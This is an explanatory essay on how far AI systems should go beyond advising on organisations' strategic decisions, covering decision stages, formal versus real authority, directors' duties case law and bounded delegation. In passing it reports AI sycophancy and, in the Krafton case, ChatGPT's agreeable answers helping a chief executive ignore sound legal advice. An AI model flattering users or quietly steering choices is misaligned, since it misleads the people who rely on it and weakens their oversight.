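# How far AI should go beyond advice in an organisation's strategic decisions

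## How an AI output becomes an organisation's decision

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise papers for their leaders, to forecast what a course of action would cost, and increasingly to recommend one. In nearly all of them a person still makes the final choice, but in a very few an AI system has a vote. Several other arrangements fall between these two and give the AI's output more or less weight. People disagree about how far an organisation should go in large decisions.

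A strategic decision commits much of an organisation's resources or sets its goals, and is hard to reverse. Buying a competitor, entering a new country and closing a hospital normally qualify. Approving a loan does not, because each loan is small relative to the bank's balance sheet. A bank also makes thousands of loans and eventually learns which borrowers repaid, so it can measure how often a scoring model errs and correct the model. A company that closes a factory cannot do this, because it makes the decision once and never sees what would have happened if it had closed a different factory.

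The two sorts of decision also differ in where people exercise their authority. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, a theoretical paper with untested propositions, points out that with automated routine decisions an executive may have exercised authority earlier, by approving the objectives, thresholds and permissions under which the system runs. For example, somebody approved the lending policy under which a system issues loans without individual sign-off, and that policy may well be strategic even though no single loan is. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams that include AI systems, applies a similar rule of thumb that organisations may delegate routine and reversible actions broadly, while costly or hard-to-reverse ones may need stronger authorisation.

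An imaginary manufacturer's orders have fallen so far that it can no longer fill its two plants. The North plant is older and costs more to run, but its workers make a part that South's workers would need a year to learn to make. The South plant costs less per unit as long as it runs nearly full and one particular supplier keeps delivering. The board expects to close one plant, and the company has an AI system that can read its accounts, contracts and board papers.

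### Six stages of a decision

A strategic decision involves framing the question, generating options, evaluating them, authorising one, executing it and reviewing the result. These six stages rarely happen neatly in that order, and an AI system can contribute to every one.

Framing determines which question the organisation tries to answer. "Which plant should we close?" assumes that a plant should close, while "How do we cut fixed costs by a fifth?" allows other answers. AI can influence the framing early through triage, which Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, lists among the services that make AI attractive to organisations. In triage, the system sorts incoming information so that managers look only at what seems to matter. If it flags North's margins every month but never South's dependence on one supplier, the board will arrive at its meeting thinking about North.

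The system can propose options that nobody in the company had time to work out, such as short weeks at both plants, a sale, or a contractor for North's special part. Park argues that this helps most when thinking of alternatives is harder than choosing among them. But the company may never consider an option that the system leaves off its list.

Most of the visible activity is in evaluation. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026), a paper from the International Bar Association's policy unit, describes systems that model best-case, worst-case and baseline scenarios for decisions such as acquisitions. Directors can also ask such a system a series of questions, such as what would happen if the supplier failed in the spring, which would cost far too much to do with human advisers alone. Some directors use AI as an opponent, including one at a company that buys many others, who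 asks it to argue against every deal (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Bana and Julka also recount a study at the Austrian company Giesswein, where researchers brought AI into executive meetings and found that it was most valuable for disrupting settled habits of thought and slowing the discussion, more than for its answers.

An organisation authorises a decision when it commits itself to it, usually by a board vote. Hill observes that many contributors can form a judgement, but only people in a few roles have permission to commit the organisation. An AI system may have no part in the vote and still have done nearly all the work of framing the decision, developing the options and evaluating them.

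The company then carries out the decision by notifying staff, writing to customers and transferring machines. Software agents, which are AI systems that carry out sequences of actions by themselves, can do much of this, and each action makes the closure harder to undo. The final stage is review. Bana and Julka suggest that boards could use AI to review past decisions and assess whether another strategy would have done better. This would be of limited help to the manufacturer, because it would have no record of closing South to compare with its record of closing North.

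### From advice to control

An AI output's effect on a decision depends on what the organisation has arranged to happen next. The table shows the manufacturer at each of six steps, from an AI that only provides information to one that has a seat with a vote.

| Step | The AI system at the manufacturer | What it takes to close North |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Summarises both plants' accounts and flags the supplier contract | The board works out the options and picks this one |
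| Ranked options | Lists five courses, with closing North at the top | The board picks the top of the list |
| Single recommendation | Advises closing North and gives reasons | The board votes to accept |
| Default | Schedules the closure for the end of the month unless the board objects | Nobody objects |
| Delegated authority | Holds permission to close any plant that runs below 60% of capacity for two quarters | The system finds the condition met and issues the order |
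| Formal vote | Sits on the board as a voting member | A majority, perhaps with the system's vote deciding it |

Information, a ranking or a recommendation from an AI is advisory if a person weighs it as one input and could readily choose otherwise. When a recommendation becomes the default, its adoption is automated, meaning that it takes effect without a fresh human decision on that case. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) illustrates the change with an AI that recommends how to share out work. In one arrangement, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same recommendations become assignments, and the burden of argument moves to employees, who must justify any override (rejecting or changing a recommendation).

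How much protection a right to object gives depends on the cost of reversing the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study the same arrangement between people and call it contingent delegation. The subordinate starts a project without asking, and the superior can stop it later, at a cost. In their model, she steps in only when the gain from reversing the project exceeds that cost. A work rota is easy to change at any time, but the cost of reversing a decision about a plant rises quickly. Once North's workers have their notices and its customers have found another supplier, that cost may exceed anything the company would gain from having chosen South, in which case an objection will fail even if it is correct. So a default that is harmless for routine work can amount to a final decision on a strategic matter, unless the time for objecting ends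 before the first irreversible action.

Delegated authority is advance permission for an AI system to commit the organisation within stated limits. The limits can stay fixed, like the 60% rule, or change with the system's record, as *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes. Their wording matters a great deal because small permissions can add up. Suppose the manufacturer's board reserves plant closures to itself but lets the system move orders between plants each month to save money. After a year, those moves may have left North half empty, making the board's later vote to close it largely a formality.

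Each of the six steps gives an AI system more formal standing than the one before, but not always more influence. A system with one vote among nine controls less than a system with no vote whose defaults always take effect because nobody stops them. Steering, in which an AI output largely fixes the choice whether or not a person signs off on it, can happen at any step, even when the system only produces a ranked list.

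### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their examples, none of which involves computers, shareholders have limited control over their board, the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions.

Their model shows why sensible people let this happen. A principal (the board, say) can find out for herself which project is best. She succeeds with probability $E$, and the effort costs her $g_P(E)$. An agent (a division manager) finds out with probability $e$. If the principal knows, she picks her own favourite, which is worth $B$ to her. If only the agent knows, she approves his proposal, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. If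 neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

and she does best by investigating until a little more effort costs exactly what it brings in:

$$(1-\alpha e)\,B = g_P'(E)$$

The left-hand side is the value to the board of looking for the answer itself. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, looking is worth $0.55B$ if the adviser knows the answer half the time, but only $0.1B$ if he always knows it. The better informed the adviser and the closer his aims are to the board's, the less the board checks and the greater the chance, $(1-E)e$, that his proposal goes through because the board has no alternative of its own. In the model, an ill-informed board rubber-stamps the proposal without being lazy or deceived, because it would probably do worse by choosing blind.

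Overload and urgency both push real authority further down the hierarchy. A principal with too many matters to decide has little time for each and ends up endorsing many projects that are not the best ones for her. As an example of urgency, Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before taking an interest usually have to approve the annual report as it stands. A good AI summary could save an overloaded director time, but the same tools also raise the volume and speed of analysis, as Hill notes, and make it easier to produce explanations that look complete.

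Park applies the argument to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority, even though managers keep the formal sign-off. The form of the output contributes to this. A forecast informs someone's reasoning, whereas a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text) typically proposes an action and gives a plausible rationale for it, which suits an executive who has only a few minutes.

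The analogy is limited because the agent in the 1997 model is a person with a career, and a main reason for giving him formal authority is that he will then put more effort into finding good projects. Software presumably needs no such encouragement, so that argument for delegation largely no longer applies. The board's half of the model still applies, but Aghion and Tirole's principal knows $\alpha$, while a board that rents a commercial system may have to guess it because, as Park stresses, the vendor has trained priorities into the system that the customer can neither inspect nor renegotiate. If the board guesses too high, it will stop checking too soon.

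AI does not always take real authority away from boards, and directors had limited real authority to begin with. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, notes that boards have historically depended on management to define the information they received, and argues that AI can reduce this dependence. She works for a firm that sells AI to boards, but her argument is reasonable. If the manufacturer's directors can run their own analysis of the two plants, they depend less on a chief executive who has wanted to close North for years. Control moves to the directors if they use the system to question a proposal, but to the system if they use it to obtain one.

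### Why a signature does not settle it

Suppose an AI system recommends that the manufacturer close North, and the board votes to do so. The board might first ask its own engineers how long South would need to learn the special part, have someone cost the opposite choice, and debate the closure for an afternoon. Or it might receive the recommendation on one page, between other agenda items, and approve it without further inquiry. The minutes would show the same resolution and the same signatures in both cases. Only in the first case would the board have used the recommendation as advice; the second would be close to the default step, whatever the board's procedures called it, because the closure would go ahead unless a member questioned it, which was unlikely.

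Hill describes one way a diligent board can end up in the second position. He calls it qualification attrition, the loss of conditions, doubts and dissent as an analysis passes from person to person. In the plants example, an analyst might write that closing North is cheaper if demand stays above a certain level and South's supplier keeps delivering, and that confidence is moderate. The AI summary shortens this, an executive's briefing shortens the summary, and the board reads that, according to the analysis, closing North is the best option. Each person's condensing was defensible, but the board has approved a conclusion without the conditions that made it true. Hill acknowledges that human staff can do this without AI, but he argues that AI may make it worse by adding more intermediate versions, and adding them faster, with each one looking finished.

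Adding another approval does little if the approver sees the same information. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that a human checkpoint can become a formality, particularly under automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The paper adds that explanations and confidence scores do not solve this on their own, since they have not reliably improved how well people and machines perform together.

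A long run of agreement also doesn't prove that a board has given up control. A board that accepted ten recommendations out of ten may have examined all ten and found them sound. A more useful question is whether the directors could have decided otherwise, which requires that they knew the conditions behind the recommendation, had time to test them, and had a workable alternative. If nobody at the manufacturer costed the closure of South, the board was hardly in a position to choose South, even though it had the right to.

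### What boards do at present

Most boards that use AI are near the information step. Lloyds Banking Group, a large British bank, became the best-known case in April 2026, when The Times reported that its directors and executives were using a "board bot". Lloyds' corporate governance director, Nicola Putland, told Retail Banker International that the bank was trialling AI tools to prepare better for discussions, with faster analysis and a broader range of perspectives. The tool has access to confidential material, and its supplier, Board Intelligence, has trained it to support work on acquisitions and financial analysis, according to Quinn, in *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*. Pippa Begg, who runs Board Intelligence, calls the present use "step one" and expects later versions to interrupt meetings and disagree, but she says a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap". The law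 firm Stevens & Bolton's *Bot on board?* (2026) reports that, in practice, directors use the products marketed as AI board members before meetings, to analyse papers and test assumptions.

International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group, has gone a little further. In February 2024 IHC (2024) announced that an AI system named Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings as a non-voting observer. Its tasks included data analysis, risk assessment and support for strategic planning. Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025) reported that a second version followed in May 2025. According to a company announcement carried by Zawya, the new version reviewed the first-quarter results and recommended that the board arrange the group's structure for tax efficiency, reinforce the focus on information technology and AI, and stay disciplined in allocating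 capital. The system had moved from supplying information to recommending strategy, though it was still called an observer. The recommendations are fairly bland, and the announcement gives no sign of whether the directors acted on them.

Breaking a stalemate is normally the chair's job, but a fund-services executive told Birchall that some boards have used AI to do it. This practice is less conspicuous than giving AI a formal vote, but it may matter more. If the manufacturer's directors split evenly over North and South and agree to follow whichever the system recommends, its output settles the matter even though the system has no formal authority. Formal votes for AI remain very rare. The main example is SKAI, an AI member with voting rights that Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund appointed to its board.

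Surveys give only a rough idea of how common this is. In the one that commentators cite most, 49% of directors said their boards were actively reviewing which decisions should stay with humans as AI improves. The survey was run by Board Intelligence, which supplies the Lloyds tool and sells board software, so it has an interest in the subject looking urgent. *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices* (Pantelides, 2026) gives the sample as 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in the United Kingdom, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East, all at organisations with revenues above £50 million. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reports that a further 34% had discussed the matter without formally proposing changes, and 15% had left it to management. It describes the 49% as having reached the "implementation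 stage", which reads too much into the answer, since a board can review which decisions should stay human and conclude that all of them should.

Two other surveys show how a company's formal adoption of AI can differ from its directors' own use. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026), a Deloitte survey of 92 public and 14 private companies, found that nearly half of the public companies had not formally enabled or standardised AI for board work. OnBoard (2026), another seller of board software, reports that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months, and that 60% of those users sat on boards with no formal AI policy. Directors often use general tools such as ChatGPT, and most of Deloitte's respondents were unsure whether their directors used such tools at all, so those companies cannot say which step their own boards are on.

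### Four views of how far to go

Some people hold that only humans may make strategic decisions. An AI system may inform a decision to close a plant, but a person has to weigh the case and choose. Others would let AI decide within limits set in advance, as long as people can withdraw its authority. A more radical position would give AI authority over any decision it makes better than the executives now responsible for it. Still others think the debate over who decides overlooks an earlier step, because a system that frames the question and ranks the options already steers the choice, whoever approves it.

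## The view that only people may decide

People who want AI only to advise would let the imaginary manufacturer's board read an AI report that favours closing the North plant. They would not let the closure go ahead by default if nobody objected, or let the system close plants itself, however good its record.

### Why a person should choose

Choosing a strategy partly means choosing goals. Suppose an AI system forecasts that closing a company's North plant would save £2 million a year more than closing its South plant, but that North's workers would have far more trouble finding other jobs. Nothing in the company's accounts determines how much hardship that saving should outweigh. British directors must have regard to employees, suppliers and the community while promoting the company's success, but Parliament did not specify how much weight to give each. A system that recommends which plant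 to close has still applied some weights, whether they came from the board or from the vendor's training. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, asks in his lecture *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) whether directors who consult an AI system about the company's "best interests" must first know whether it measures them by shareholder return alone or also by environmental and social considerations.

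People seldom know how much weight they give each goal precisely enough for a board to set the weights in advance and leave the rest to the software. A director might agree in January to "the lowest cost consistent with fair treatment of staff" and discover in June, with a list of redundancies in front of her, that she had meant something else. Boards find out what they want partly by working through the options. This is a good argument about rare, large choices, but a weak one about questions that really are about means, such as which plant could take over the other's orders more cheaply.

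People harmed by a decision can also reasonably demand an explanation from someone who made it. A worker at North can ask the chair why the board closed her plant, tell him what it overlooked and occasionally change his mind. British employers who propose 20 or more redundancies at one site must consult the workers' representatives about ways to avoid them, which would be pointless if nobody on the employer's side could be persuaded. English courts expect a public body that consults on closing a hospital to do so while its plans are still forming, and to consider the responses conscientiously. A language model can write fluent reasons for a recommendation, but they may not describe what produced it.

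Directors also make up reasons after they have decided, and company law rarely obliges them to explain a strategy to the people it hurts. So this argument is stronger for public bodies than for companies. It still allows AI a large role, because a director can take her reasons from an AI report if she has examined them and would defend them as her own.

Another argument is that someone who holds a power on behalf of others generally may not pass it on without permission. Shareholders elect particular people to a board, and legislation gives councils and ministers their powers. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), an English court quashed the housing minister's refusal to allow a gravel pit because his policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. Although the housing minister had formally made the decision, the court held that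 he had in effect let his colleague make it. A council with a policy of closing whichever libraries an AI system ranked lowest would probably be open to the same challenge.

This last argument would hold even if AI were excellent at strategy. But it shows only that a board may not hand over its power without permission, which shareholders or a legislature could grant. Defenders of human decision-making must return to the points about ends and reasons to explain why shareholders or a legislature should refuse.

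### The rule that directors be human

Company law partly reflects this view. Many legal systems require directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings rather than legal persons such as companies. They also limit whose advice directors may cite in their defence if a decision goes wrong.

| Jurisdiction | Who may be a director | Whose advice directors may rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Natural persons only | Officers, employees, board committees, and experts whom the company chose with reasonable care |
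| Canada (federal companies) | Individuals only | Officers and auditors on the accounts, and people whose profession lends their reports credibility |
| United Kingdom | At least one natural person; companies may hold other seats | No general statutory list; courts ask whether the director took reasonable care |
| Germany (management boards of stock corporations) | Natural persons with full legal capacity | Independent and qualified experts, on conditions set by the courts |
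| Australia | Individuals aged 18 or over | Employees, professional advisers, other directors and committees, after an independent assessment |

Section 141(b) of the General Corporation Law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. Section 105 of the Canada Business Corporations Act has the same effect because it disqualifies anyone who is not an individual. The United Kingdom has a looser rule. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only one human director, and other companies may fill the remaining seats. Parliament legislated in 2015 to restrict this practice, but ministers had still not brought the restriction into force a decade later. An AI system still cannot be a director under British law, because it is not a legal person of any kind. A British company could appoint as a director a second company that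 followed its software in everything, but if the second company were also British, it would need a human director of its own.

AI systems announced as directors usually have less power than a director. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, and the press hailed it as the world's first AI director. Bell notes that Vital could observe but had no vote. A New South Wales estate agents' institute gave its chatbot, Alice Ing, the title of adviser.

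The rule guarantees only that human beings hold formal authority, so a board can comply with it while approving whatever the software recommends. Some countries extend directors' duties to "shadow directors", outsiders whose instructions the board habitually follows. Bell concludes that an AI system with that much influence does not qualify under Australian law because it is not a person, although he asks why a rule aimed at real influence should exclude it. Any requirement that the human directors do some of the deciding must therefore come from the rules on delegation and advice.

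### What a board may hand over

The law lets boards delegate most of a company's business, and they do. Section 141(a) of the Delaware statute puts a company's affairs under the management or direction of its board, which allows officers to run the company day to day. Delegation is more restricted for bigger decisions. Under section 141(c), even a board committee made up entirely of directors generally may not approve a merger that needs a shareholder vote, so it would be odd if software could. That restriction does not cover plant closures. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court treated an informed decision to delegate as an exercise of business judgment, but held that directors may not give up their core management duties. The manufacturer's board could properly let its operations chief choose which plant to close. It is less clear whether the board could let an AI system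 choose, since the officers to whom boards normally delegate are people with their own duties to the company.

In Britain, section 173 of the Companies Act requires a director to exercise independent judgment. She may follow advice, and the company's constitution may allow her to delegate, but she must make up her own mind on whatever she has not delegated. Section 174 also requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. A court compares her with a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge expected of someone in her role, plus any further knowledge she has. A former data scientist on the board would therefore have to use that knowledge when assessing an AI forecast, while a colleague who knows nothing about software would still have to meet the ordinary standard.

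The litigation over the collapse of Barings, a bank that a single trader ruined in 1995, established that directors who delegate must still understand the business well enough to supervise it. A director who could not say what question the manufacturer's AI system answered, or from which data, would struggle to meet that test. The American law firm Goodwin (2026) similarly advises that directors whose boards use AI need a working literacy in the tools but no technological expertise. South Africa's King V, a voluntary governance code that the country's Institute of Directors published in 2025, makes an organisation's governing body responsible for governing technology, including AI.

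### Relying on an AI report

Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on its officers and employees, or on any other person whom the company selected with reasonable care and whose expertise covers the matter. Because an AI system is not a person, the protection for experts probably does not cover a report that comes directly from the system. If the finance chief checks the analysis and presents it as her own, the directors can rely on her.

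An officer who presents an AI's conclusion to her board has to understand it. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union approved the sale of the company at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They had no valuation study and had not read the agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. It refused to treat the talk as a report they could rely on, partly because the chief executive knew little about the terms himself. If an officer reads out an AI conclusion she cannot explain, her board would be in much the same position as Trans Union's directors.

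Germany has a more explicit test. In 2011 its Federal Court of Justice considered a claim against former board members of ISION Internet AG, who had relied on lawyers over a capital increase that turned out to breach company law. Under the ISION criteria, directors who lack the expertise to answer a question may rely on an adviser if they give the adviser a full account of the circumstances and the necessary documents, the adviser is independent and qualified for the question, and the directors check that the answer is plausible. The court had legal advice in mind, so applying the criteria to the manufacturer's AI report is an extrapolation.

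**Full information.** The AI system may do well here, since it can read every contract and ledger that the company gives it. But an engineer may be the only one who knows that South's workers would need a year to learn to make North's special part. Someone has to list what the system saw and ask the people who know the plants what is missing.

**Independence.** Whoever writes the question can bias the answer, as can any priorities the vendor trained into the system. If the chief executive has wanted to close North for years and asks the system to "set out the case for consolidation at South", the answer is hardly independent. Bell also lists sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with their users, among the weaknesses directors should watch for. The board could reduce this problem by asking someone with no stake in the outcome to put a neutral question to the system, and then the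 opposite case.

An AI system has no licence or specialism to show that it is qualified, as a lawyer does, so the board would need other evidence that it answers this sort of question well. The board could get that evidence for parts of the report, for instance by comparing the system's past cost forecasts with what the plants spent, but it has no comparable record for the recommendation as a whole. On qualification alone, the board might reasonably rely on the forecasts but not on the recommendation.

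In a 2015 decision, the same court explained that directors should check an expert's advice for plausibility but need not redo the work. They should check whether the adviser had all the necessary information, took it into account, and gave consistent answers to the questions a layperson would ask. The manufacturer's directors could ask what happens if South's supplier fails, and see whether the report's figures change accordingly. A second AI system might suggest good questions, but the directors themselves have to be satisfied with the answers. Language models write plausible prose even when they are wrong, so this check needs more care with an AI report than with a human one.

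The four tests cover questions that directors lack the expertise to answer, so an AI report could pass them all and still leave the choice open. The manufacturer appointed its directors to decide matters like which plant to keep, and they could not easily claim that they lacked the expertise to do so.

### ASIC v Bekier

The first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI came on 5 March 2026, in a case about the casino company The Star Entertainment Group. The corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), had sued former chief executive Matthias Bekier, former chief legal and risk officer Paula Martin and seven former non-executive directors, alleging that none of them had shown the care and diligence that Australian company law, in section 180(1) of the Corporations Act, requires.

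The case concerned money laundering risks. Star did business with "junkets", firms that bring wealthy gamblers to casinos, even after reports linked the largest of them to crime. It also let customers use China UnionPay cards for gambling, which the card company prohibited, and misled its bank about it. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) records that the court found Bekier and Martin in breach on several of these matters, including their failure to bring problems to the board, and dismissed the claims against all seven non-executives. In June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000 and banned them from managing companies for six and seven years respectively, according to Bright Law's *Financial Services and Credit Case Notes June 2026* (2026). *Ex-Star CEO Fined $700K, Banned 6 Yrs On Director Breaches* (Wilson, 2026)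 reports that Bekier's fine was about half of what ASIC had sought. Both executives are appealing the findings of breach, and ASIC has accepted the result for the non-executives.

AI came up because of the board papers. The non-executives argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, some of which arrived only minutes beforehand. Justice Michael Lee rejected this, holding that a board controls what it receives and must insist on papers it can use. He still cleared the directors, because the information they had did not give them cause to inquire further. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*, a law firm's account of the judgment, adds that several of ASIC's allegations depended on hindsight.

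Justice Lee thought that "principled and transparent" use of AI could relieve some of the overload that such papers cause directors, and he saw nothing inherently wrong with the help. He worried that directors might come to depend privately on machine summaries while management went on sending unreadable papers. He wanted boards to adopt formal policies on AI use. Bell's researchers checked the public board charters of 21 large Australian companies, and none covered AI use. Justice Lee's central statement was that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", because each director's obligation is personal. The law firm Clayton Utz takes this to mean that directors cannot delegate the duty at all (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *The role of AI in corporate governance*). Ashurst, another firm, likewise takes it to mean that AI cannot replace genuine engagement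 with the papers.

The remarks support the view that only people may decide, but they do not bind later courts because they are obiter, meaning that the judge could have reached the same result without them. ASIC began the case in December 2022 over events that predated ChatGPT, and nobody's liability depended on the use of AI. Shadow AI Watch (2026), a website that follows workplace AI, reports that the law firm Wotton + Kearney also classed the remarks as obiter. They deal mainly with summaries of board papers, so applying them to an AI system that recommends a strategy would extend them.

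Lawyers also differ about why Justice Lee reserved judgement for people. *The unread board pack* (2026), by Maddocks, another Australian firm, suggests that the poor reasoning of current models partly influenced him. If that were the main reason, the restriction would weaken as models improved. The statement about a personal obligation gives the restriction a firmer basis, because the duty belongs to the director however well the software performs.

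A less noticed part of the case affected the result and may matter more. Bekier claimed the protection of the business judgment rule, under which courts defer to directors who decided in good faith, without a conflict of interest and on adequate information. The defence failed over the junkets because, on his own evidence, he had never considered the matter and so had made no decision for the rule to protect. The same reasoning could apply to a board that lets an AI recommendation take effect by default. If North closes because no director looked at the schedule, the directors may struggle to show that they exercised any judgement.

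### Experts whom directors cannot check

Directors rely on actuaries' models of pension funds that few of them can follow, and nobody calls them negligent. In *Bekier* itself, the court confirmed that directors may rely on management's information and advice without verifying it until something arouses, or should arouse, their suspicion. If that is acceptable, it looks inconsistent to refuse to rely on an AI system because no director can check its workings.

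Defenders can reply that the actuary does more than calculate. She has passed examinations, her client can sue her, and she will probably refuse to sign something she believes to be wrong. A Delaware case that Bell describes, *Fortis Advisors v Krafton* (2026), illustrates the difference. The chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, wanted to escape an agreement to pay up to $250 million more for a studio it had bought. The company's legal team warned him that dismissing the studio's key staff would not remove the obligation and would invite a lawsuit. He consulted ChatGPT, whose compliance made the lawyers' sound warning easier to ignore, and followed almost all of its recommendations. He lost in court, where his conversations with ChatGPT became evidence.

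But these differences are institutional and could change. Vendors could accept liability for AI reports, and independent bodies could test the systems. A reply that would survive such changes is that experts normally answer only part of the question. The actuary estimates the pension deficit and leaves the board to decide what to do about it, whereas a recommendation to close North already includes a judgement that the savings outweigh the jobs and the risks. On this view, directors may rely on AI forecasts that none of them could reproduce, as long as they make that judgement themselves.

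Management consultants and investment bankers also recommend whole strategies, and boards often accept them with little argument. Anyone who objects to unexamined deference to AI has to object to those boards as well. *Van Gorkom* suggests that Delaware's courts would object too, at least in extreme cases.

### Whether ignoring AI could be careless

If AI analysis is good and cheap, a board that refuses to look at it may be failing in its duty of care. Bell reports that the law professor Andrew Godwin asked in 2023 whether directors have a duty to use AI and broadly answered yes. The standard of care is what a reasonable director would do, which changes with the tools available. The best-known precedent is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which an American appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because his tugs lacked working radios that would have received the weather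 forecast. Most other tugs had no radios either, but the court did not accept common practice as an excuse.

Directors may come to use AI in their decisions anyway. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, expects directors to compare their decisions with the predictions of their company's AI and to rely on it in hard cases. In the speech *It's tough being a director*, which Bell quotes, Longo (2026), chair of the Australian regulator ASIC, assured directors that the law does not expect them to be oracles and urged them all to embrace AI with a clear view of its risks. No Australian court has yet recognised a duty to use AI, and Maddocks warns that a director who relied solely on AI to find the issues in her board papers would face a significant risk of liability.

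People who think only humans may decide can accept a duty to consult AI, because they don't object to its advice. The tug's captain needed the forecast, but he still had to decide whether to sail. A board that reads the AI report, finds that it undervalues North's special part and closes South has used the report properly, even if the choice turns out badly. The business judgment rule should protect that board as much as one that followed the recommendation.

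A duty to consult AI could push cautious directors into accepting recommendations they doubt. If the decision turns out to be wrong, a director who followed the AI's report can cite it in her defence, while one who rejected it has to explain why she thought she knew better. Courts could counter this by asking directors for their reasons just as readily when they accept a recommendation as when they reject one.

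## The view that AI may decide within limits people set

Organisations routinely let someone commit their money without asking the board each time. A regional manager may sign contracts up to a fixed sum. A pension fund's trustees give an investment firm a mandate that sets out what it may buy, how much risk it may take and what it must report, and the firm then chooses the individual purchases. Banks and brokers have let software trade within limits for decades. People who favour bounded delegation would extend this practice to some decisions that boards now make themselves. For example, the imaginary manufacturer's board might let an AI system divide £5 million a year of maintenance spending between the North and South plants, and the board would review the results each quarter.

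### Why a mandate might be enough

A board that approves forty AI recommendations a year can give each one only a few minutes. If it instead spends a day setting one mandate for the AI, it can discuss what it wants, how much it could bear to lose, and when it would withdraw permission. The directors might well exercise more judgement this way, even though they never see the individual cases.

Supporters of delegation also hold that responsibility falls on whoever set the limits and failed to revise them. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls, without needing to find a person who had chosen the trades. Knight had put a $2 million limit on the account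 that collected the stray positions, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading. Supporters can cite the case, though it also shows that a written limit may have no effect.

Those who want a person to decide each case would answer that boards learn what they want only by working through the options. This is a serious problem if the AI is allowed to choose which plant to close, but a much smaller one if it is allowed to schedule repairs.

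### Levels of automation

Engineers worked on the same question long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, proposed a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer might share a decision. In the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000, the computer gives no help at level 1 and suggests a single option at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

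The 2000 paper also separated four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different level. The manufacturer could automate almost all of its cost analysis and still leave the choice of plant to its directors. Parasuraman and his colleagues were warier of automating the selection of decisions where mistakes have serious consequences, partly because people who only monitor a machine can lose track of the situation and lose their skills.

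A higher level does not reliably give better results. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, distinguish authority, which is what a system may decide, from autonomy, which is how independently it decides in practice. An AI system with permission to reorder stock that still asks a manager every time has authority but little autonomy. Their autonomy score is

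$$AS = w_1\,IR + w_2\,(1-CR)$$

where $IR$ is the share of tasks that the system set for itself, $CR$ is the share on which it consulted someone, and the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a system that set 60% of its own tasks and consulted on 20% would score 0.7.

A test of the score used 240 runs of a simulated beer supply chain, with AI agents instructed to act at five levels of autonomy, from leaving the user in charge to letting the user only watch. Greater autonomy was associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, with no statistically clear effect on the factory or the wholesaler. The simulated user approved every request, so the experiment could not show whether advice from a real person would have helped.

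### A policy that adjusts the AI's weight

A mandate can also change as evidence about the AI accumulates. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Matthew Dixon works out such a policy mathematically. It decides how much weight to give an AI recommendation against a reference recommendation, which comes from a process that the organisation has validated independently, such as an established budgeting model. The organisation then carries out a mixture of the two:

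$$u^{Exec} = \alpha\,u^{AI} + (1-\alpha)\,u^{Ref}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the AI, between 0 and 1, and is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in Aghion and Tirole's model. If the AI system proposes spending £40 million on new machinery, the reference process proposes £25 million and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the company spends £29.5 million ($0.3 \times 40 + 0.7 \times 25$).

To set $\alpha$, the policy starts from three AI outputs: a recommendation, a statement of the AI's own confidence, and probabilities for conditions that nobody can observe directly, such as whether demand is entering a weak period. Bayes' rule combines those probabilities, $q_t$, with what the company expected before the report, $\Pi_t$, to give an updated belief in each condition $i$:

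$$b_t(i) = \frac{q_t(i)\,\Pi_t(i)}{\sum_j q_t(j)\,\Pi_t(j)}$$

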